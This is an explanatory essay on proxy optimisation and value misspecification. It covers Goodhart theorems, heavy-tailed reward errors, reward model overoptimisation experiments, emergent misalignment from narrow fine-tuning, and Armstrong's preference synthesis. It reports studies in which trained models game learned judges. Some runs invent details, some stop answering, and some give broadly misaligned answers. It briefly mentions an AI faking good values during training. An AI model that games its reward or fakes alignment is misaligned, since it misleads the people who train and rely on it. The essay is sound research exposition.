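|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the AI uses spare resources and makes good trades, so real value rises along with the proxy. In the last step, it gives up all remaining diversity and well-being to gain about 0.1 on the proxy.

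Their first theorem is that whenever the AI settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

This doesn't yet show that the final state is bad, so their second theorem adds a condition called compactness. Loosely, if the world changes far enough in any direction, the resulting state is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, real value ends up below any given level if one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Diminishing returns can produce this condition. As the AI pushes an attribute higher, each extra unit of resources adds less real value, while the attributes that lose those resources keep shrinking.

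*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026), a philosopher's study of the same model, argues that compactness is the wrong condition, in one respect because it is too weak. Suppose people care about happiness x and beauty y, real value is x + y, and resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The AI maximizes a proxy that includes only happiness, so it ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. For people who start with 3 of each, real value falls from 6 to about 4.25. For those who start with 2 of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, and the second group avoids a loss because beauty cannot fall below 0.

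In another respect compactness is too strong, because it excludes every value function that limits how bad an outcome can be. For example, squashing the value of happiness and beauty onto a scale from 0 to 1 would violate compactness, but the AI would still sacrifice all the beauty.

Neth suggests replacing compactness with a condition called *Actual Balance*. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any possible world in which it fell to its minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, proxy optimisation eventually makes things worse than they are now. This follows almost immediately from the first theorem, so the argument depends mostly on whether the condition is true.

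The toy model in which an AI leaves out autonomy shows how much Neth's condition, Actual Balance, assumes. If real value is the sum of the square roots of its components, Actual Balance holds only if people already live in a world worth more than 99.5% of the best possible one. If the lowest component determines real value, Actual Balance holds in any starting world worth more than zero. The condition is therefore a precise way to say that nothing else can make up for what the AI left out. That is plausible for consciousness, but much less clear for most of what a developer might leave out.

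Both versions also describe only where optimisation ends. Neth points out that we can't infer from them how quickly the AI gets there without further assumptions about its path.

The first theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can guarantee steady gains if they keep replacing it with one that counts whatever currently matters most per unit of resources. This proof assumes that the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in. If the AI can also hold the uncounted attributes constant, a suitable series of proxies leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that to choose the right proxies, people would have to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and they usually use a proxy because they can't.

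### Valuing everything in the wrong proportions

Suppose developers omit nothing, so the AI cares about everything people care about. Cross and colleagues examine this case in their third model, which builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. Both the real value function and the proxy increase whenever any attribute increases, but they may weigh the attributes differently. Neth mentions the same possibility, giving the example of someone who doesn't know the right weights and simply adds up the attributes.

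An AI like this always chooses an outcome on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which no valued thing can be increased without reducing another. By Theorem 6.1, if the set of possible outcomes is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. So for every point on the frontier, however bad, there is a proxy that includes everything people value and still leads the AI to that point.

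One example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and how satisfied the customers are. It can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals, or cheap ones for many poor meals. Some proxy that increases with both attributes is nonetheless highest at the extreme of this tradeoff where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

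In Armstrong's formula, any q strictly between 0 and 1 gives some weight to both Ana's choices and her happiness, so it is a proxy of this kind. The nursing home, her own plan and the weekend nurse are all on the frontier, since each beats any other on at least one scale. The bliss drug is also on the frontier when happiness is capped at 10, because nothing else scores 10. If the real q were 0.5, the drug would be worth 5 points and the nurse 7, and no such proxy could produce a result worse than 5.

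If happiness is capped at 9 instead, the drug scores 0 for respected choices and 9 for happiness, while the nursing home scores 2 and 9. The nursing home is better on one scale and equal on the other, so the drug is no longer on the frontier. The drug would then never maximize a proxy that gives positive weight to both scales, however wrong the weights were.

The damage depends on the worst point of the frontier. If every outcome there is acceptable, people only have to get the list of attributes right. If some are terrible, the weights have to be roughly right as well. An AI whose proxy has the right attributes but the wrong weights can reach the worst of all possible outcomes, on or off the frontier, only if the set of outcomes has an unusual shape, such as a tilted diamond with a corner that no other point beats or loses to on every attribute. Cross and colleagues regard both such shapes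 and the opposite case, in which wrong weights never do any damage, as unnatural.

### Errors with heavy tails

These models compare the outcomes of different proxies but leave out how large a proxy's errors typically are. Thomas Kwa and his co-authors studied the size of errors in a setting closer to real AI training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train a language model to produce responses that score well. They usually also subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original, or base, model. They measure this distance by *KL divergence*, which grows as the new model more often produces responses that the base model rarely gave.

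*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score of a response as V = U + X, its real value plus an error. The penalty is supposed to keep the language model among responses where the error is small. Whether it does depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. They become rarer at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

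Suppose training raises the share of responses whose error exceeds a threshold t to 10/t. For any t, this raises the average score by at least 10. The penalty is roughly the new share times the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the original one. In this table, the original share is 1/t² for the heavy-tailed error and e^(−t) for the light-tailed error.

| Threshold t | New share above t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
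|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the language model can gain at least 10 points with almost no penalty by giving an absurdly overrated response once in 100,000 times and leaving its other responses unchanged. It then scores far better than the base model without being any more useful, which Kwa and his co-authors call *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name overstates the result, because the model is no worse than it was before training, whereas a catastrophic proxy in the railway example leads to the worst possible outcome.

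With a light tail, the same gain always incurs a penalty of about 10. A flawed proxy is good enough when the error and the real value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the real value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, weakening the penalty makes the real value rise without limit.

They find a similar split when the AI picks at random among outcomes that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the real value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average real value of the selected outcomes approaches the average for all outcomes. For this kind of search, the theorem supplies the sort of condition that Carlsmith found missing from the extremal Goodhart argument, but it doesn't show that errors in learned values meet that condition.

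To study real errors, Kwa and his co-authors examined two open-source reward models, the larger of which had seven billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and ran an automated search for sequences with unusually high scores. The scores looked light-tailed, except for an ambiguous result when one of the models scored random text. The search found only modest scores, on sequences that the base model would almost never produce. These results are somewhat reassuring about these two models, but the tail of the scores is only indirect evidence about the error. Their reassuring theorem also assumes that errors and real value are independent, which they think is probably not true in practice.

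Later work supports the focus on tails. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising a proxy remains useful while the real goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, with the real goal getting worse as the proxy score rises, in some cases without limit.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) examines a different way to optimise, in which a model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As long as n is limited, this method avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a broad class of errors, including many heavy-tailed ones, but not those with tails as heavy as 1/t². That makes sense, because keeping the best of n can't make any response more than n times as likely. Making the overrated responses 10,000 times as common,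 as in the table's second row, would take at least 10,000 tries per answer. So the damage depends on the optimisation method as well as the error.

### Bad proxies exist, but how common are they?

Most of these theorems prove that some bad proxy passes a test, but they don't show how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their spiked proxy as not particularly natural. To estimate how often it would arise, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training could produce, which their model doesn't include. The low-penalty policies in Kwa's theorem are also only one family of high-scoring policies. Kwa and his co-authors think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely move far from the base model, which might let real value rise too.

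The railway example shows how much the distribution of errors matters. Suppose training leaves the AI wrong about 105 of the 1,048,576 settings, or 0.01%. If those settings are chosen at random and their ratings are random numbers between 0 and 1, at least one almost certainly gets a rating above 0.9, the highest rating of any other setting. The AI's top-rated setting is then effectively random, so with enough power the AI causes a crash a quarter of the time, just like one that sets the switches blindly. In contrast, an AI that is wrong about every setting by up to 0.01 loses at most 0.02, by the 2ε bound, although its average error may be more than a hundred times larger. Which case is more realistic depends on what kind of errors training produces.

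There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. A *simplicity prior* gives each function a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A function with strange spikes seems likely to need a long program, so its weight may be tiny.

As Cross and colleagues explain, this doesn't determine the probability of catastrophe, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The catastrophic proxy is simple in a language with a one-word command for it, but can be arbitrarily long in another. The calculated probability can therefore be almost anything. A definite answer would require identifying the language that matches the biases of an actual training process.

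Strange functions may not need long programs. In the finite railway, a program could compute the correct ratings, find the lowest one and replace it with 1. That program would be only slightly longer than one that just computes the correct ratings, much as the absurd account of Ana differed from the sensible one by only two minus signs. A neural network probably wouldn't learn that function, but measuring simplicity by program length doesn't explain why.

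A preference for simplicity could favour a different kind of error. If human values are complex, the correct function is long, so a training process that prefers short functions may miss it. The function would be shorter if it counted fewer attributes or weighed them all equally. Simplicity might therefore make the spike unlikely but omissions more likely. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an AI that keeps optimising drives any omitted attribute to its lowest possible level. How bad that would be depends on which attributes are missing and how low they can go. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses a similar question.

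Cross and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on training alone and should limit how hard an AI optimises, for instance with quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-rated share of actions. The railway table supports this advice even though nobody knows how likely a bad proxy is. At k = 50 the AI had achieved almost all the value available, so more power could add little except harm.

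## What do trained AI systems show about small errors?

Cross and colleagues could not say how often training would produce a bad proxy, because that depends on the errors real training makes. Image generators, language models and the reward models used to train them provide some evidence about those errors.

### Faces that nobody described

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), compared human values to faces. Developers train an image model on photographs without specifying that faces have noses, and the faces it produces almost always have them. She gave eight examples from a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist, and said she hadn't cherry-picked them. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that developers could make such failures very rare if they wanted to.

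She compared the missing boredom in Yudkowsky's example to a missing nose in a child's drawing, and said trained systems rarely make that kind of mistake. She couldn't think of a slight error that would be catastrophic, and asked whether an AI that valued satisfaction a little too much relative to joy would really be a moral disaster.

Grace also questioned how small the target is. People's values probably differ even after long reflection, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on chance events along the way. If human values cover a range, an AI whose values fall within it leaves you no worse off than if some other human had shaped the future. She made an exception for an AI that fakes good values during training.

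Critics of the comparison answer that a face generator produces typical faces, while an AI pursuing a goal looks for the outcome that scores highest. Researchers can show the difference by training one network to generate faces and another to score how face-like a picture is. The single most probable image from the generator is an ordinary human face. But a program that searches for the picture with the highest score usually finds a nightmarish image that no person would take for a face. The scoring network has learned only to separate faces from the other pictures in its training, and the search quickly reaches pictures unlike any of these, much as in the extremal Goodhart argument.

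Developers get good pictures by combining the two networks, so that the search raises the score while staying near images the generator is likely to produce. Defenders of Grace's comparison think an AI could plan the same way, using a learned sense of what sensible plans look like. Ana's household AI would then consider the kinds of things good carers do, and would rarely consider the bliss drug. The critics reply that this works for faces because good faces are typical ones, whereas people will want powerful AI systems to find plans that nobody has tried. The face comparison therefore supports Grace's view of the errors a system makes while imitating people, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that searches for a maximum.

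### Does it help that language models understand values?

Matthew Barnett made a related argument about language in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). MIRI's researchers had written for years about how hard it is to give an AI a function that separates valuable outcomes from worthless ones. Yudkowsky's example was a genie who is asked to get your mother out of a burning building and does it by throwing her out. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

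Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, the OpenAI model released that year, usually did what people meant and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. He expected developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to such a model, ask how good it was and use the answers as an adequate value function. He thought it mattered that the answers were visible, because an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 wanted good outcomes. He concluded that specifying values had turned out easier than MIRI expected, but that this was only one of the two problems MIRI had thought would be hard, the other being to get an AI to care about those values.

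In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky objected that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of, and that he had always considered shaping its preferences the hard part. In his view, complexity matters because developers would have to get something large and intricate into the AI's preferences using methods that are already unreliable. Barnett replied that he had never accused MIRI of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

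One reader restated the dispute in terms of description length. If complicated values need a long description, a system that gets its goals partly by chance is unlikely to end up with them, but a programmer can now write a very short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his side. Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the analogy unfair because the stranger would be slower than the AI and lack context, while a language model could be part of the AI itself.

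The argument about the stranger doesn't consider what happens when a strong optimiser searches for outcomes that get a good answer. A judge can be right about every ordinary question and still give its highest rating to something terrible, as the railway proxy did. Barnett said in the discussion that he was making no claim about fragility, and he found it plausible that an AI with every human value except an objection to murder would be catastrophic. His evidence is therefore about the complexity of value and doesn't settle whether value is fragile.

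People also disagree about whether today's models share human values or only understand them. Several commenters asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Vojta Kovarik thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the real question is whether powerful ones would do so robustly, meaning that they would care about nothing else, carry the values into new situations correctly, and hold up under far more optimisation. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason for some optimism. Language models must grasp concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to structure their motives. Natural selection, by contrast, had no way to aim human motives directly at spreading genes.

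### Training against a learned judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback allows a more direct test, because it already uses a learned model of human judgement as the thing to maximise. The difficulty is that measuring real quality at every step takes an enormous number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by letting a large reward model stand in for people:

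1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters marked the better answer in each pair. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. These were the proxies.
3. They optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.
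4. They then scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)  reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how fast quality improves at the start, β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it, and R is 0 for the starting model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Beyond that point, the formula predicts worse answers than the model gave before any optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

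Best-of-n needs a very large n to do this much harm. Its KL divergence is about log n − 1, so if the gold score peaked at n = 1,000, the gain would not disappear until n reached about 50 billion. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The fall in the gold score shows that the proxies' errors were not all independent, normally distributed noise. If a proxy equals a normally distributed gold score plus noise of that kind, optimising the proxy never lowers the gold score. Part of each gain on the proxy is noise and the rest is real, with an even split if the noise varies as much as the gold score does. Some of the errors may have had heavy tails, or the search may have reached answers for which the proxy no longer tracked quality at all.

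Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peak gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. So within that range, a more capable model didn't exploit the proxy's errors any faster. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping the training early, preventing some of the decline without improving the best gold score available at a given KL divergence.

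Later methods that train no separate reward model show the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), researchers trained language models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and used GPT-4 to compare the results with reference answers. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) found that overoptimisation persists across model sizes and training methods, and that it can begin before a model has gone through its training data once.

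### When quality levels off instead of falling

Optimising a flawed proxy doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answer that optimisation makes more common.

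Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured this in small open models with one to two billion parameters. Two larger reward models together supplied the gold score, and a judge model from an unrelated family checked it. For each run, they calculated the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not match. A share of 0 means all the improvement was real, and a share above 1 means quality fell.

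After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the unmatched share was between 41% and 66%. In the run that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, it grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score stopped improving but fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations. They attribute the small size of this drop to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the loss was 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 under two stronger penalties.

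They also asked the models 300 factual questions and roughly 300 about laws, novels, towns and other things that don't exist. The table gives the results before and after training.

| Model and the proxy that trained it | Unmatched share of gain | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen proxy | 41% | 41% → 35% | 10% → 10% | 83% → 97% |
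| Llama, Qwen proxy | 61% | 35% → 30% | 21% → 10% | 95% → 100% |
| Qwen, Llama proxy | 43% | 41% → 21% | 10% → 67% | 83% → 17% |
| Llama, Llama proxy | 66% | 35% → 2% | 21% → 98% | 95% → 30% |

Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, so models trained against it made up more details. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and models trained against it typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving one. The bottom row is the most worrying for a good-enough standard, because the model almost stopped answering simple questions while its gold score on ordinary prompts held nearly steady. It would have passed a test of average quality.

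One fault, following a user's wrong suggestions, was about as common after training as before. Both proxies scored a wrong answer that the user had suggested about the same as an answer that resisted the suggestion, although the gold score for the wrong answer was much lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that training makes the faults a proxy rewards more common, and that faults it merely fails to penalize persist. This result is milder than the end state in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but these runs stopped long before any such point.

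*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows a clearer decline. The reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and the test prompts differed from the training prompts. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Both studies cover 600 steps of training, so a developer can't tell from the number of steps alone whether quality will level off or collapse.

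### A narrow fault that spreads

Overoptimisation concerns errors in the judge, but a narrow fault in the training examples can also change a model's behaviour far more widely, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model (trained it a little further) on computer code with security holes. Afterwards, it gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so it was apparently connected to the purpose behind the code.

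The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. It is as if Ana's household AI had been taught to recommend rash investments and then became careless about her father's medicines.

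This fits badly with Grace's picture of learned errors as slight distortions. An error confined to one topic in the data became a general change in behaviour, which supports Wentworth's point that "small" depends on the measure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers an explanation. It reports a pattern of internal activity, present in the model before any fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of bad training data all drew on. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding it to a model that had received no bad training made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the effect worse.

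Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also trace part of the effect to the original model. The original model's internal activity on a test question could predict how badly it would answer that question after the narrow training. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere. If these explanations are right, a little bad training can do so much harm because the model has already learned from its earlier data how to behave badly in general, and the new examples only have to bring that out.

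These results don't prove that value is fragile. The experimenters chose bad examples on purpose, whereas developers mostly make scattered mistakes. The damage is also uneven, and most answers were still acceptable in the experiments whose rates are given here. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), those rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or when researchers move the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, and the usual measure doesn't separate bad aims from a general loss of ability. The effect seems robust, since researchers have reproduced it in many families and sizes of model, even when they changed only a tiny add-on to the model's weights, but they disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

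Good training might spread as widely as bad training, which would help anyone trying to build an AI that is good enough. In the *Activation Steering* experiments, researchers took a direction in the aligned model's activity that corresponds to honesty and added it to the misaligned Llama model. This raised honesty well above its starting level, to as much as 79.4%, and cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to as low as 20.8%. Making the model more honest therefore also repaired up to about half of the damage to its other virtues. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers adjusted the model's activity while it ran instead of training it on good examples.

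### How hard the experiments push

None of these experiments tests a system that optimises without limit over the whole future. Even at n = 60,000, best-of-n can only select text the model might have written anyway. The reinforcement learning runs go further, but the models still only write text for a judge. They can't gather resources, change what the judge sees or stop the researchers from restarting the run, all of which matter in the arguments of Yudkowsky and Carlsmith. The emergent misalignment experiments only count bad answers and don't optimise the resulting bad values.

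Extending the fitted curves to such a system would be guesswork. Gao and colleagues warn that their reinforcement learning formula probably fails even very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. Their gold model is also learned, so if optimisation found answers that both it and the proxy scored too highly, the curve would keep rising.

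## Is there a broad range of acceptable ways to combine a person's preferences?

Gao and colleagues could measure the drop in quality because they had a gold model to compare their proxies with. Armstrong thinks a person contains no such model. In 2019 he published a research agenda for building a utility function out of the preferences a person already has. He wanted the function to be adequate, not necessarily elegant or philosophically ideal, and he hoped that the many arbitrary choices made in building it wouldn't matter much. He gave this approach at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI.

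### From thoughts to a utility function

In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that an AI must first find the pieces of a person's preferences and then combine them. He said that people have strong opinions about how to combine the pieces, but that finding them matters more because it settles what human preferences are made of.

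Armstrong looks for the pieces of a person's preferences in their mental models. Someone planning a trip to the cinema imagines the film, themselves and perhaps a friend, and prefers the version with the friend. Almost nothing else in the universe affects this picture, so Armstrong calls the preference *partial*. He and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't reveal such preferences, but a mental model is a fact about the person's mind. Two women might both stay in with their fathers every evening. If one pictures an evening out as a relief and the other as a betrayal, they have different partial preferences. Armstrong admits that treating these pictures as a person's preferences is a normative assumption that no empirical fact requires us to make.

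The procedure then runs roughly as follows:

1. Collect partial preferences, each with a strength. Where Ana has no opinion yet, ask her a short hypothetical question, such as whether she would go out on Friday if the neighbour sat with her father. The question must be short because a long scenario could create the preference it was meant to reveal.
2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to every possible situation. A fear of muggers might become a dislike of violence and theft in general.
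3. Put the groups on a common scale, so that a point of one can be traded against a point of another.
4. Adjust the weights using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences.
5. Combine everything into one utility function. By default, Armstrong adds up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. He treats preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, as more fragile, and combines them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one.

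Suppose Ana cares about having her choices respected with strength 3, being happy with strength 3 and looking dutiful to the neighbours with strength 1 (the numbers are made up). She also wishes, with strength 2, that she didn't care what the neighbours think. That wish lowers the neighbours' weight to 0, the minimum. If she also wants to be a little kinder to herself, with strength 1, the weight on happiness rises to 4. The weight on her choices is then q = 3/7, or about 0.43, and the AI hires the weekend nurse. But if she has no wish to be kinder to herself and instead wants, with strength 3, to be someone who sticks to her decisions, q is 6/9, or about 0.67, and the AI carries out her plan exactly.

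Armstrong wants the end product to be a utility function because he expects anything else to drift. An agent with inconsistent preferences loses value by its own standards, so it comes under pressure to change them, with results nobody can predict. He does not want to remove the inconsistencies by having people reflect until all their preferences agree. The easiest way to reach that agreement is to have very simple preferences, and he thinks losing valuable preferences is a much bigger risk than having an untidy set. For the same reason, he distrusts a method that leads very different minds to similar conclusions, because it must discard most of what it was given. Carlsmith, by contrast, found some reassurance in his guess that slightly different versions of one person would often converge.

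### Bleggs, rubes and missing comparisons

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong worked through the procedure by hand for an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") into bins. The robot's answers vary with the wording of the question, so each partial preference has an average strength and a spread. The robot dislikes seeing any object leave the room on the conveyor belt. It prefers a rube on the floor to one on the belt but has no such preference for bleggs, so nothing connects the value of a blegg on the belt with the value of a blegg elsewhere.

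Armstrong's default in such cases is to give the two groups the same average value. He points out the odd result that some places on the belt get a positive score, although common sense wouldn't give one to any of them. He then adds a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which removes the belt from the robot's values. A person without a suitable meta-preference would be left with the odd scores.

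The robot also has to decide what to do with purple cubes. It could ignore them, treat them as imperfect rubes, or put them in their own bin between the rubes and the bleggs. All three rules are consistent with everything the robot wanted before the purple cubes arrived. Armstrong says the choice will depend on how machine learning extends the robot's concepts, on the designers' defaults or on the robot's meta-preferences. So a synthesis involves many more free choices than the single weight q. In the discussion of *very different very adequate outcomes*, someone made the same point about people, saying that several different functions could express a person's preferences equally well because they extend the person's behaviour to new situations equally well.

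The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner supported the aim of the agenda but questioned its design in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He compared it with the early history of image recognition, when researchers spent years designing features by hand, but much larger models with almost no hand-designed features later worked better. Armstrong's list of preference types and rules for combining them looked to him like another set of hand-designed parts. Steiner wrote that someone who wants to build a dam first learns how water, steel and concrete behave, and that nobody yet knows the equivalent facts about learning values.

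Steiner was especially wary of meta-preferences because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out. Each further layer of such reasoning made him trust the result less. In Ana's example, one sentence about sticking to her decisions was enough to replace the nurse with a plan that makes her miserable. Steiner agreed that Armstrong's scheme needs this layer, since without it nothing would make the separate answers consistent.

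He also doubted that everyday agreement guarantees agreement about the future. People who want to be healthy mean roughly the same thing now, whether they are thinking of their organs or of health in general. With better technology, one of them might be glad to become a cyborg and another might be horrified. A reader replied that travellers learn foreigners' values reasonably well despite having different brains, and that an AI could find the cases where plausible interpretations of a person's preferences disagree and ask the person about them. Steiner didn't trust people's answers about distant futures, because people contradict themselves and haven't thought about such cases for long enough. Armstrong shares some of this distrust and gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he argued against moving into futures where people's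 moral categories break down, since a large loss there seems more likely to him than a large gain.

### From 5% to 95%

If none of these choices has a correct answer, it matters a lot whether all the results are tolerable. Armstrong argues that they are, using a weighted sum of preferences (Uₚ) and happiness (Uₕ) in which the weight q on preferences ranges from 5% to 95%. At 5%, people are happy, and the AI follows their preferences where this doesn't make them unhappy. At 95%, people get whatever they prefer unless it makes them extremely miserable. Over the whole future of the universe, the two could lead to very different worlds, but Armstrong thinks neither would be really bad. He expects people to care where q lies, but thinks few would risk the survival of the universe to move it within that range.

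He sets aside the case in which the AI can maximise both at once, for instance with a pill that makes people happy while they go on pursuing their preferences. Where the two really compete, the result depends on how quickly each good runs into diminishing returns. Suppose an AI divides a fixed stock of resources between them, and each good grows with the square root of its share, so that four times the resources doubles the score. If preferences receive a share x, then Uₚ = √x and Uₕ = √(1 − x), and the AI's best choice is

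x = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

The table shows the results for someone who actually weights the two goods equally. The last column is for someone who thinks a life is only as good as the worse of the two.

| The AI's q | Resources for preferences | Uₚ | Uₕ | Share of best score, equal weights | Share of best score, worse of the two counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% | 100% |
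| 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.24 | 0.97 | 86% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 74% | 7% |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 | 71% | 0% |

On the equal-weights measure, the person keeps most of the value even when the AI's q is badly wrong. But q = 0 isn't much of a disaster on that measure, since it keeps 71% of the value. In the last column q = 0 is a disaster, but q = 5% is nearly as bad. Armstrong needs a standard on which q = 0 is terrible and q = 5% is fine, and neither column gives one.

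An absolute standard could make a low weight acceptable. In this model, an AI with q = 0.05 spends about 1/360 of its resources on what people prefer. If its resources grow 181-fold, that share will equal half of the original resources, which is what an even split would have provided. A person who needs a certain amount of say in their life, rather than a certain proportion of the best possible amount, could then be well served by a weight of 5%. A weight of 0 would still give them nothing, however much the AI's resources grew. This is probably the best case for Armstrong's range, and it depends on a future with far more resources than people have now.

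It also assumes diminishing returns. Suppose a person puts a weight of 0.6 on preferences and 0.4 on happiness, and an AI acts on a synthesis that swaps the two weights. With square-root returns, the AI gives preferences 31% of the resources where the person would have given 69%, and the person keeps 92% of the best score. If each good instead grows in direct proportion to its share, the AI gives everything to happiness, because happiness has the larger weight in its score. The person then keeps 67% of the best score, and preferences get nothing, no matter how many resources the AI has. An example from Cross and colleagues has the same structure. People value 2a + b, while the AI maximises a + 2b. If a and b compete for one budget with proportional returns, the AI produces only b, and people get half of what they could have had.

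Under proportional returns, a synthesis that puts 49% of the weight on preferences and one that puts 51% on them lead to opposite futures, each leaving out one of the two goods. Whether human values have proportional or diminishing returns is partly an empirical question. A person's comfort seems to level off as resources grow, but a wish for as many happy people as possible might not.

### Why should 5% be safe if 0% is a disaster?

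Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI safety, found Armstrong's argument too vague. He asked why, if a q close enough to 0 brings disaster, 5% isn't close enough. Dai also compared a halving of value to a 50% risk of existential catastrophe. If extinction has a utility of 0 and the best future has a utility of 1, an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between a guaranteed future with a utility of 0.5 and a 50% chance each of extinction and the best future.

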